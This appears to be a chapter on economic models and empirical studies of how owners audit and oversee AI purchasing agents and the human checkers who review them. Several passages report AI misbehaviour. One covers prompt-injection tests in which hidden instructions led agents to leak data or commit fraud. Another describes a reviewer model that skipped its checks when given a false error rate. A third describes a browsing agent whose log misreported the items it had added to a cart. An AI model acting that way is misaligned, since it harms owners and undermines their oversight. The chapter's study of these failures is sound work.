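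In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7 percent of the money was missing. The promise reduced this by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical road. Villages audited during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have reduced the losses, as a committed audit rate is supposed to do.

But about 20 percent of the money was still missing, even though the certainty of an audit should have stopped the theft completely. An audit doesn't necessarily lead to punishment. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which don't prove that anyone stole. If only a share s of audits of divergent purchases lead to a penalty, the agent compares g/(g + f) with ms instead of m. When the gain equals the penalty, even auditing everything fails unless more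 than half of those audits lead to punishment. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to fear from a public reading, and in their villages the audits brought the missing share down to an estimated 6 percent.

The money that still went missing mostly did so where auditors found it hard to check. Villages overstated the quantities they had used, and hardly any money went missing through inflated prices, since anyone can look up the price of gravel. The auditors also did not look at who got the jobs, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on it for pay, when the average chance was 30 percent. Olken thinks officials may have replaced theft with favours to their families, but they could also have hired relatives because they trusted them to do the job well.

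In a separate random draw, Olken picked villages in which to hand out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. About half of these villages also faced the certain audit. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent but had little effect on the missing money on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' participation had a large effect in villages without the audit, but that this effect disappeared in villages with it. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect an effective auditor to do it for them.

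### When more discretion saves money

Monitoring can also make purchases more expensive. Oriana Bandiera and colleagues ran an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who buy ordinary supplies for government offices. Government accountants normally had to approve their purchases. When the researchers shifted some of that authority to the officers, the officers paid about 9 percent less with no loss of quality. The saving was larger where accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance bonuses did little, except where accountants did not cause delays.

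The officers may still have diverged from what the government wanted, but the approvals cost more than they saved. In the small firm's terms, k had been too low because it included only the checker's time. If waiting for approval adds 9 percent to the price of a $40 order, each check costs $4.60 instead of $1. This raises the checking threshold from 2.5 percent to 11.5 percent, so the firm should let a much worse agent buy without asking.

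VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, recommends giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. These audits don't delay purchases, but they often can't recover the money. An owner who decided case by case would then see no benefit in auditing, so the arrangement depends heavily on her commitment to the audit rate.

It also depends on how many agents would take advantage of her. In an experiment with a US telemarketing company, Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor varied how closely the company seemed to check employees who phoned people to ask for donations. Callers could claim pledges that nobody had made, which the company detected by phoning donors back. The study covered 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

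Some employees cheated much more when monitoring fell, but many did not take advantage of it at all. Those who cheated more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. The summary gives the difference in response between the two groups as 78 percent, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

The inspection game treats all agents as the first group. Suppose instead that fewer than one clerk in 40 would ever cheat, and that those few would cheat on every order. A firm that could not tell which clerks were cheats would lose less by checking nobody than by checking everyone, at least until it learned who they were. Treating employees well could lower the share who cheat, and watching everyone to catch a few may raise it.

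### When the game fits AI agents

A fixed AI model, one that its developer does not update in response to the errors owners catch, does not gain when a wrong cartridge goes through or lose when the owner notices, so announcing an audit rate will not make it more careful. Its p does not depend on m, and the earlier models of checking apply.

The company that runs the model does have a stake. In an example from Garbuz and colleagues, a customer pays for AI-written code but cannot see which model wrote it, so the supplier could save money by using a weaker one. Compiling the code is a nearly free first check, and hiring a programmer to read it is an expensive second one, so the customer should decide in advance which results of the first check will lead to the second. They note that no supplier has acknowledged misreporting its model. They add that the same service can perform better or worse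 at different times, which would make a quiet substitution harder to prove.

Fees from merchants would tempt a vendor more directly. Suppose a vendor earns 80 cents by steering an order to a shop the firm would have refused, and expects to lose $24 in future business if the firm finds out. The firm could make steering unprofitable by committing to audit one order in 30. Without that commitment, and with the usual $1 check and $40 loss, the firm would end up with 25 such orders per thousand and miss about 24 of them. Because the vendor gains little relative to what it risks, a firm that commits can deter steering at low cost, but a firm that doesn't commit will audit too rarely to catch most of it.

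Retraining could make even a model with no stake respond to checks. If a developer trains the next version on the purchases that owners refused, it will make fewer of the mistakes owners catch but keep making the ones they miss. The small firm's agent placed 30 bad orders a month, and the firm caught 25 of them. A new version without those 25 would place five, all among the routine orders that nobody checks. Undetected divergence would stay the same, but it would rise if the training also rewarded every approved purchase, because that would reward unnoticed bad orders too. Some random, thorough audits would give the developer examples of the mistakes that ordinary checks miss.

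Sellers may respond too, since software agents will be able to compare far more prices than people do. In the model of competing for inattention, if only 5 percent of buyers never compared prices and A rose to 90 percent, the average price of the $100 product would fall to about $9.50. Sellers would then have more reason to look for features the agents do not compare, such as delivery terms or durability. They could also set prices just below preset spending limits. If owners let their agents spend up to $200 without asking, a shop that would have charged $180 might try $199.

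## Learning that an agent is reliable and noticing when it changes

In the models so far, the owner knows her agent's divergence rate, p. A real owner has to estimate it, mostly from the orders she checks, and her estimate can go out of date when the vendor updates the model or she switches vendors.

### How many clean checks are enough

Suppose the small firm fully checks n orders, picked at random, and finds nothing wrong. An agent with divergence rate p would produce such a run with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is below 5 percent, the owner can reject that value of p with 95 percent confidence. The highest rate she cannot reject solves

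(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is roughly

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean checks, for example, let the owner rule out a divergence rate above about 3 percent.

She should stop checking only if p is below the checking threshold, which is 2.5 percent for the small firm. Showing that p is that low takes 119 clean checks, which cost $119. A firm that places 1,000 orders a month could finish them in four days, but a household whose agent orders twice a week would need more than a year.

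Lijo ties the rule to the threshold in this way, so expensive mistakes require a much longer record. If a wrong box of pens costs $4, the firm can stop checking pens after 11 clean orders. If a wrong laptop costs $400, it needs 1,197 clean orders. The firm may never buy that many laptops, so a good record alone may never justify a decision to stop checking such purchases.

The test is also strict, since an agent that diverges on 1 percent of orders, well under the threshold, would get through 119 checks without a mistake only 30 percent of the time. One mistake need not disqualify the agent, because 188 checks with a single bad order give the same assurance as 119 with none. The 95 percent confidence level is also a convention. Checking an agent that diverges on 1 percent of orders wastes 60 cents an order, and not checking one that diverges on 5 percent wastes a dollar, so a firm that has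 ruled out rates much above 5 percent could reasonably accept less certainty.

The orders the owner checks must also resemble the ones she will stop checking. A clean run of routine orders is weak evidence about orders from new suppliers, where the firm's agent used to get one in five wrong. The checks must also catch errors reliably. If a quick look catches only a quarter of bad orders, she needs about 480 clean looks instead of 119.

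### What it costs to be wrong about the agent

Lijo also worked out what an owner loses by misjudging p. In the search model, where finding a mistake costs s on average (40 cents for the small firm), an owner who believes p is x times lower than it really is stops looking too soon, and x times as many bad orders get through. She saves s ln x on looking but loses s(x − 1) more on missed mistakes, so each order costs her an extra

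s(x − 1 − ln x)

Lijo concludes that it is better to trust an agent too little than too much. When an agent diverges on 10 percent of orders, an owner who thinks the rate is 1 percent doesn't look at all. She saves 92 cents an order on looking but loses $3.60 more on mistakes, which leaves her $2.68 worse off. An owner who thinks every order is wrong looks for twice as long as she should and is only 56 cents worse off.

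For a good agent, though, trusting too much costs less than trusting too little. If 2 percent of orders diverge and the owner thinks only 0.2 percent do, she again stops checking, but she misses few divergent orders and loses only 12 cents an order. If she thinks the rate is 20 percent, she loses 56 cents an order. With the small firm's numbers, tenfold over-trust costs less than tenfold under-trust for any agent that diverges on less than about 3.7 percent of orders.

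Too much trust is harder to correct than too little, however, because an owner who trusts too much stops checking. She then learns of a mistake only if it causes trouble later, for instance when somebody tries to fit the cartridge. An owner who trusts too little keeps checking, and can revise her opinion when she finds nothing wrong.

Lijo tested over-trust in an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs drafted by another AI. When its instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Given the true rate, it never skipped the check. The false figure raised the share of briefs that went out with a mistake from zero to 22.5 percent. Based on the times stated in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes a brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified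 hardly helped. In 26 of another 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. The test used one model whose instructions stated the times involved, so it is better evidence of how over-trust works than of how often people over-trust.

### An agent that changes

A clean record is evidence only about the agent that produced it, and agents can differ a great deal. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports tests by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which hidden instructions told AI agents to leak data or commit fraud. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's newest models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the tests, and they measured resistance to attacks rather than ordinary purchasing errors, such as ordering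 the wrong paper. Still, a firm that switched vendors and relied on its old agent's record could badly misjudge the new one.

Suppose the agent makes no divergent purchases until it changes for the worse, which happens with probability h on each purchase. The firm audits a share m of orders at random. After a change, each bad order has a chance m of being the one that an audit catches, so on average there are 1/m bad orders, counting the one caught. The firm then corrects the agent. Its cost per purchase is about

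km + hL/m

The first term is the cost of audits and the second is the loss from changes. (The second term also charges for the bad order that the firm catches in time, which slightly overstates the cost but does not affect the best m.) Auditing a little more costs k and saves hL/m², and the two are equal when

m = √(hL/k)

A similar square root set the best interval for checking subscriptions.

If a change comes once in 5,000 orders, or about every five months for the small firm, it should audit 8.9 percent of orders. For an agent a hundred times steadier, it should audit 0.9 percent:

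| Orders between changes | Audit rate | Bad orders per change | Undetected per thousand orders | Cost per thousand orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.9% | 11 | 2.0 | $179 |
| 500,000 | 0.9% | 112 | 0.2 | $18 |

The steadier agent is better on average, with about a tenth of the undetected divergence and a tenth of the cost. But when it does go wrong, the problem lasts for ten times as many orders, and the firm loses about $4,500 instead of $450. If the change makes one order in 20 bad, the firm takes more than two months to notice, instead of about a week. A milder change takes even longer to notice but does the same total damage, because the firm always has to wait until it audits a bad order.

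Auditing this agent is worthwhile even before the change, because catching the first bad order also stops the ones that would have followed. The checking threshold leaves out this benefit, so it implies that the firm should not check an agent that has so far placed no bad orders.

The formula assumes that a single bad order reveals the change. If 0.6 percent of orders were bad all along, one more would not show that the agent had changed, and the firm would have to wait for an unusually high number. The formula also assumes that an audit always detects a bad order. If audits catch only a quarter of the bad orders they examine, the best audit rate doubles to 18 percent, and even then 22 bad orders occur per change.

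Another assumption is that nothing else alerts the owner. If the vendor announced every update, the firm could check only the 119 orders after each one. With an update every 5,000 orders, that would cost about $24 per thousand orders. These checks would nearly always expose an agent that had started to diverge on 5 percent of orders, though they could miss a smaller decline.

The firm must also be able to fix a problem once it finds one. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only two clearly described ways to recover from a bad action. Undocumented recovery tools may exist, but an owner choosing an agent could not count on them.

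The owner also has to know h, which is hard to learn because changes are rare. If she audits 0.9 percent of orders from an agent that changes every 5,000 orders, her cost rises from $179 per thousand orders to about $900. If she audits 8.9 percent of orders from the steadier agent, her cost rises from $18 to only $90. So Lijo's advice to err towards distrust holds here even for a very good agent, provided the doubt is about whether it will stay good.

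### Regular reviews and surprise inspections

Random audits deter an agent that would behave badly between scheduled ones. A fixed AI model cannot plan around a schedule, so its audits can be evenly spaced, which avoids long gaps. If a change made every order bad, auditing every eleventh order would let about five bad orders through on average before one was audited, while random audits at the same rate would let through ten. If only a few orders went bad, most audits would find nothing under either method, and the spacing would matter much less.

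*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) compares inspections on fixed dates with inspections at random. In its model, a firm's quality shifts between high and low, depending partly on the firm's effort, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. A regulator can pay to learn the current quality and publish it. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect on fixed dates, waiting after each inspection until it is uncertain enough about the firm's quality, because another look too soon would reveal almost nothing. If it mainly wants the firm to try hard, it should inspect at random, at a constant rate.

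The effort requirement explains the difference. With fixed dates, the firm has least reason to try just after an inspection, so the next date must be near enough to motivate it even then. Suppose quality has a chance to change about once a year, the firm discounts the future by 5 percent a year, and effort costs half of what a perfect reputation earns. Fixed inspections would have to happen roughly every seven months, but random ones could be ten months apart on average.

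When the regulator wants both information and effort, the best plan may combine scheduled and random inspections. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a fixed period, or "holiday." When the holiday ends, it inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest to a pool from which it draws at random. An owner with several purchasing agents could do the same, but she would need to check more than one order each time, because one clean order is little evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent makes mistakes on 5 percent of orders, checking 59 orders would give her a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake.

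The best inspection schedule also depends on what the agent's effort achieves. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball (2023) models an employer who inspects someone working on a long project and fires them if they are shirking. Periodic inspections are best if work mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random ones if it mainly delays a breakdown. Careful purchasing mostly prevents trouble, which favours random inspections of a human buyer. But Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find in *Relational enforcement* that when agents can report their own lapses, fixed inspection cycles achieve the most compliance, with inspections suspended while a reported lapse lasts.

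In these models, inspection continues for as long as the relationship does, but many employers watch new staff more closely than long-serving staff. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, explains why that can be sensible. The employer in the model chooses what evidence of effort to collect and when to dismiss the worker. The best evidence is occasional bad news that leads to immediate dismissal, and this news should become rarer and more reliable the longer the worker stays. In a version where the employer does not always need effort, a trial period can end in dismissal or in a permanent post.

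In Wong's model, monitoring declines because a long-serving worker has more to lose from dismissal. The employer has nothing to learn about the worker's character, so the decline does not reflect growing trust. An AI purchasing agent does not value its job, so this reason for monitoring less doesn't apply to it, though it might apply to a vendor with a growing account. The agent's owner needs evidence that the agent is still as good as it was, and length of service is not enough.

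### How oversight changes with experience

The best evidence on what experienced owners do comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40 percent.

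Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent among people with around ten sessions, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. This is evidence against a simple decline in watching, which should have reduced interruptions. An owner who looked only at approvals would have missed it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

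The interruptions do not show that people watched the agent as much as before. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some interruptions may have replaced refusals. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks. Only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in four months, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An owner should intervene less if the agent really is improving.

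Experience with the subject seems to matter as well as experience with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions and found that one instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Across all users, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The people who delegate most per instruction are therefore often those best able to recognise a bad result, though a study of this kind cannot show that their expertise made the delegation safe.

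People also seem to save their attention for decisions they care about. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed. Approving so many requests could be sensible if nearly all of them were harmless. A buyer doing the same would check the shopping list carefully and approve the payments with little scrutiny, which works as long as the agent buys what is on the list.

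Shopping may not follow the same path. Programmers can test software before release and can often undo a change, but a buyer can't test a nonrefundable flight before paying for it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Data & Society's study of a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes setting an agent's limits beforehand, watching it work and auditing it afterwards, and treats all three as necessary. An owner whose agent buys in seconds has little chance to watch it work, so she depends more on limits and audits.

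### Why a clean record may mislead

Experiments with planted mistakes show whether reviewers notice errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study, and once in each session it replaced an approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

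Fifty harmless requests would not justify that much trust, since by the rule of three they are compatible with a rate of harmful requests of up to 6 percent. But the testers had less reason to check the requests than the owner of a real project would, because a disaster in a test environment would not have hurt them. Anthropic also published these results to support replacing approval requests with an automated check.

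The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* made the mistakes harder to see. Its 36 participants wrote short programs with a coding agent, which sometimes produced code that passed the supplied tests but was wrong. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79 percent of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They had usually done some checking of their own, but this checking produced something that could have exposed the mistake only about half the time.

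An owner who caught bad orders at that rate would need about 300 clean checks, not 119, to justify stopping, and if she were as confident as these participants, she would not know that she needed the extra checks.

Visible failures made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Right after a task the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed half of the hidden mistakes. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only one in 11. Only six people saw a correct task in between, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a single success is very weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, so people who were estimating p would hardly have changed their minds that fast.

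Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using an agent that browses the web. One participant asked it to put a pizza and side dishes in a shopping cart, and believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items when it had added only two. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find mistakes faster. It did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed a mistake were more confident than before. Each study had only 12 people, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

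An owner's ability to check an agent's purchases may also decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. If that happens with purchasing, a check that finds no problems will become weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, and the owner should audit more to compensate. The evidence comes from other kinds of work, so the speed of any decline in purchasing is unknown.

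Halfway through the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They then fixed 51 percent of hidden mistakes, up from 28 percent, though some of the gain may have come from practice. They did not make more checks, but they aimed them better. Their confidence barely changed. Owners seldom get such feedback on purchases, because a bad order they approved looks the same in the records as a good one.

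## Paying a person to check the agent

A firm that hires a clerk to check its agent's orders has trouble telling whether the clerk checked them, because an approved order looks the same in the records either way. A clerk on an hourly wage doesn't bear the cost of missed mistakes, as an owner doing her own checking would, and could save effort by approving orders without opening them. The firm could pay the clerk for results instead, but this becomes more expensive as the agent improves.

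### Why a better agent makes checking dearer

Suppose a full check costs the clerk k, or $1 of effort, and the firm pays a bonus R for every order that turns out right. A clerk who checks is sure of the bonus and ends up with R − k. A clerk who approves without looking still collects the bonus whenever the agent was right, which is worth (1 − p)R on average. Checking pays the clerk only if

R ≥ k/p

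The firm has to offer the clerk $20 an order for $1 of effort if the agent diverges on 5 percent of orders, and $200 if it diverges on 0.5 percent. Nearly all of this money rewards the clerk for the agent's work.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and called it the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Cachon says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better."

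The bonus is worth paying only if it is less than pL, the loss a check prevents. For the small firm, this means the divergence rate must be above √(k/L), or 15.8 percent, whereas an owner who did the checking herself would keep checking at rates down to 2.5 percent.

| Divergence rate | Bonus per order | Loss prevented per order | Cheaper choice | Undetected per thousand | Cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
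| 20% | $5 | $8 | Pay the clerk | 0 | $5,000 |
| 16% | $6.25 | $6.40 | Pay the clerk | 0 | $6,250 |
| 10% | $10 | $4 | Don't check | 100 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $20 | $2 | Don't check | 50 | $2,000 |
| 0.5% | $200 | $0.20 | Don't check | 5 | $200 |

When a clerk does the checking, undetected divergence can reach about 158 per thousand, six times the limit when the owner checks for herself. The firm's overall cost also rises when the agent improves from 20 to 16 percent. That could not happen with the owner checking, because she could always keep her old routine, whereas a clerk on the old bonus would stop checking once the agent improved.

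According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms in this position may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It also advises them to look for AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The small firm's original agent fit that description, because 20 of its 30 bad orders were among the 100 orders from new suppliers. A $5 bonus on each of those 100 orders would cost $500 and save $800. If the 30 bad orders were spread evenly over all 1,000 orders, the firm would have to pay about $33,000 to save $1,200.

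The same mechanism can raise pay in other jobs where people work alongside AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025), better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

The paradox is weaker if the clerk has something to lose. A firm could pay a flat $1 an order and fine the clerk k/p for each missed mistake. A diligent clerk would never pay the fine, and the checks would cost the firm only $1 each. Few people would accept a $200 fine for missing a $40 cartridge, but the threat of dismissal can have a similar effect. If keeping the job is worth $5,000 to the clerk, a 4 percent chance of dismissal for each missed mistake is equivalent to that fine. The calculation also assumes that every clerk will shirk whenever it is profitable, but many of the telemarketing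 employees in the earlier experiment did not.

The firm has to find out which orders were wrong before it can reward or punish anyone. If it found only half of the mistakes the checker missed, it would have to double the bonus.

### Other ways to pay for accuracy

A more elaborate bonus might be cheaper. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, studied a worker who corrects an AI's answers and chooses how much effort to put in. The employer sees only which final answers were right, and pay cannot be negative, which rules out fines. If pay rises by a fixed amount with each right answer, and the worker does not mind risk, the expected payment must be at least

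C/p

where C depends on the least effort the employer wants. Paying for a random sample of answers does not avoid this. A firm that looked at one order in ten would have to pay ten times as much for each right one.

They then allowed any rule under which a right answer never lowers pay, such as a prize for reaching a target or a reward for agreeing with other workers. For a worker who does not mind risk, the expected payment must still be at least

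C log(1/p)

As the agent improves from 5 percent divergent to 0.5 percent, the lower limit on cost for fixed bonuses rises tenfold, while this one, which has a different C, rises by about 77 percent. Both limits keep rising as the agent improves, and the cheapest workable scheme may cost more than its limit.

The small firm's numbers show how much the form of the bonus can matter. Suppose the clerk gets one bonus for a whole batch of n orders, and only if every order is right. Checking the whole batch then pays if the bonus is at least

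nk/(1 − (1 − p)^n)

With a 0.5 percent agent, this comes to $200 for a single order, about $20 an order for a batch of ten, $2.54 for a batch of 100, and $1.01 for a batch of 1,000. A clerk who skipped a thousand checks would almost certainly miss a mistake and lose the whole bonus, so the bonus barely has to exceed the cost of the effort. But for a given batch size, the price rises as the agent improves. If the agent were a hundred times better, the batch of 1,000 would cost about $20 an order.

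A firm with many orders can therefore avoid much of the paradox, but doing so shifts a lot of risk to the clerk. If full checks caught only 90 percent of bad orders, a clerk who checked all 1,000 would still lose the month's bonus about 39 percent of the time. If a mistake was discovered on the second day, the clerk would have no reason to check anything else that month.

### Planting errors for the checker to find

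Yin and colleagues propose paying for something other than accuracy. The employer deliberately puts wrong answers among the AI's output and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If a share ρ of the orders are planted errors and the bonus for finding one is b, a full check earns the clerk ρb on average. The clerk checks if

ρb ≥ k

If a firm pays a clerk for each planted error found, the clerk's incentive to check does not depend on the divergence rate, the share of orders the agent gets wrong. Suppose the firm plants errors in 2 percent of the orders and pays $50 for each one found. A clerk who checks a thousand orders finds 20 planted errors and earns $1,000. If that just compensates for the effort, a slightly larger bonus makes checking worthwhile, whether the agent gets one order in 20 wrong or one in 200.

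Yin and colleagues show that a worker who can choose how closely to look will increase effort until a little more of it costs as much as it adds to the expected bonus. Under the effort formula used earlier for the small firm, where c is $4, the clerk catches a share ρb/c of all mistakes, which here is a quarter. Undetected divergence would be 37.5 per thousand with an agent error rate of 5 percent and 3.75 with a rate of 0.5 percent, so it falls in proportion to the error rate.

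Planting errors makes checks cheaper, but not always worth buying. The bonuses in that example would cost about $250 per thousand orders. The checks would save $500 if the agent gets 5 percent of orders wrong, but only $50 if it gets 0.5 percent wrong. The method matters most where mistakes are rare and expensive. If a wrong laptop costs $400, fully checking an order from an agent with a 0.5 percent error rate saves $2 on average. That check would cost about $1 with planted errors, but $200 with a bonus for accuracy.

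The owner can also use planted errors to measure how many mistakes the clerk catches, which ordinary approvals do not show. A clerk who copies a planted error always fails the check. Data-labelling companies already mix test questions with known answers into their work, but a worker can usually pass those by copying the AI, because it usually gets them right.

The method works only if the clerk cannot tell planted errors from real orders without checking them. If the firm planted an order for a crate of dog food, the clerk would learn to look for dog food but still miss the cartridge for the next printer model. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers or reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Real mistakes are more convincing, but a good agent makes few of them. Reused mistakes also include only the kinds that someone noticed, so a clerk could become very good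 at finding those without getting better at finding others.

A purchasing firm must also intercept any planted order that the clerk approves, or it will pay for the wrong goods. And it must make needless queries costly to the clerk, who could otherwise query every order and collect every bonus. Workers in the original model can't do this because they have to supply the right answer. The theory has barely been tested with people, since the experiments in the paper simulated workers who respond to pay exactly as the model assumes.

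### Choosing a less reliable AI

A firm might do better with a worse AI if a better one makes people careless. Athey, Bryan and Gans worked out when this could be true in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate, replacing the boss's investigation with an AI that finds the boss's preferred project with probability E. An employee also searches and finds a project with probability e, which depends on effort. The employee's project gives the firm a fraction α of the best project's value.

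Suppose the AI has the final say. The employee's search matters only when the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives the employee less reason to search. In one worked version, e is simply 1 − E. If the best project is worth 1, the firm's payoff is

E + α(1 − E)²

With α at 0.8, the firm gets 0.8 without AI. An AI that succeeds 37.5 percent of the time lowers this to 0.69, because the employee's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. The firm returns to 0.8 only when the AI succeeds 75 percent of the time, and it gets 0.91 when the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time.

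Athey and colleagues also consider giving the employee the final say. The employee then works harder, but still relies on the AI as a backstop. The firm may gain from what they call "antagonistic AI," a biased AI whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because the employee will search harder to avoid using them. This is worthwhile only if the bias hurts the employee enough relative to how much it hurts the firm. The firm always prefers a better AI if the employee's interests are far enough from its own, or if effort does not respond much to the AI's quality.

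In the worked version, the harm comes from AI with a middling success rate. Once the AI succeeds more than 37.5 percent of the time, each further improvement helps the firm, so a firm whose agent gets 98 percent of orders right would gain nothing by making it worse. When the AI in the model fails, it reports nothing, which signals the failure, and the employee's project takes over. A purchasing agent that picks the wrong cartridge gives no such signal, so its mistakes go through unless somebody looks for them.

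### How checking skill changes what people do

So far the person has chosen only how hard to work. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker can also do the job by hand, and the employer sees only the results. The worker described earlier could not spot the AI's errors at all, and giving the worker some skill at checking produces abrupt changes.

Under the paper's default values, the AI is right 65 percent of the time, and a worker doing the job by hand is right 75 percent of the time. A worker's checking skill is the share of the AI's mistakes the worker would catch by checking as hard as possible. A worker who needs 1.25 units of effort to do the job by hand will do so with a checking skill of 33 percent. With a skill of 34 percent, the same worker gives the job to the AI, checks a little over half as hard as possible, and catches 23 percent of its mistakes. This makes the worker only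 slightly better off, but the success rate drops from 75 to 71 percent and the employer's payoff drops from 7.1 to 6.2.

The employer therefore loses because the worker got slightly better at checking, and doesn't recover the loss until the worker's skill reaches about 43 percent. The worker is still choosing rationally, because the employer bears most of the cost of the extra failures.

As with the full check, the change is sudden because the payoff is linear, here in the share of jobs handed over. Huang and colleagues found that the switch became gradual when they made each further bit of delegation cost the worker more than the last.

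A small difference in how fast a worker does the job by hand can move them from manual work straight to unchecked delegation. A worker who can't spot the AI's errors does the job by hand if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort, and otherwise delegates it without checking. Among workers who already delegate, checking declines more gradually as skill falls. Someone who needs 2 units to do the job by hand catches only about 11 percent of the mistakes at a skill of 30 percent, and checks nothing below about 25 percent.

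In this model, rewarding workers for checking makes more of them do it, but the employer has to be able to see the checking. Giving workers a larger share of the gains from success helps with some workers but not others.

To show how real data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues used records from one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician alone got every finding right in 17 of 38 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. The model predicts this combination of saved time and lower accuracy, but the drop in accuracy was only two cases.

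### Recruiters with good and bad AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others each had one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or 100 percent of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it.

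These are the results for the last 32 applications, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| AI | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

(The figures add the estimated effect of each AI to the average without AI.)

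Recruiters with the 85 percent AI clearly spent less time than those with the 75 percent AI, but not noticeably less than those with no AI. The weaker AI made people look longer. Recruiters in all the groups clicked to reveal information about the same number of times.

The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. On that scale, recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

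Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85 percent AI would have achieved that score without recruiters. The recruiters overruled it often enough to lower the result to 74 percent, so they relied on it too little. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI added practically nothing to its score. For a simple prediction task like this, Collins would remove the people.

He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some." Recruiters may have responded to this wording rather than to the numbers. If so, a less flattering description of a good AI might keep people alert.

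The behavior of the recruiters whose AI was always right also fits poorly with the contracting paradox. They had read in their instructions that its recommendations were correct more than 99 percent of the time, so they had almost no reason to check. They still spent 19 seconds on each application and wrongly rejected its advice about 15 percent of the time.

### Fact-checkers with a more or less certain AI

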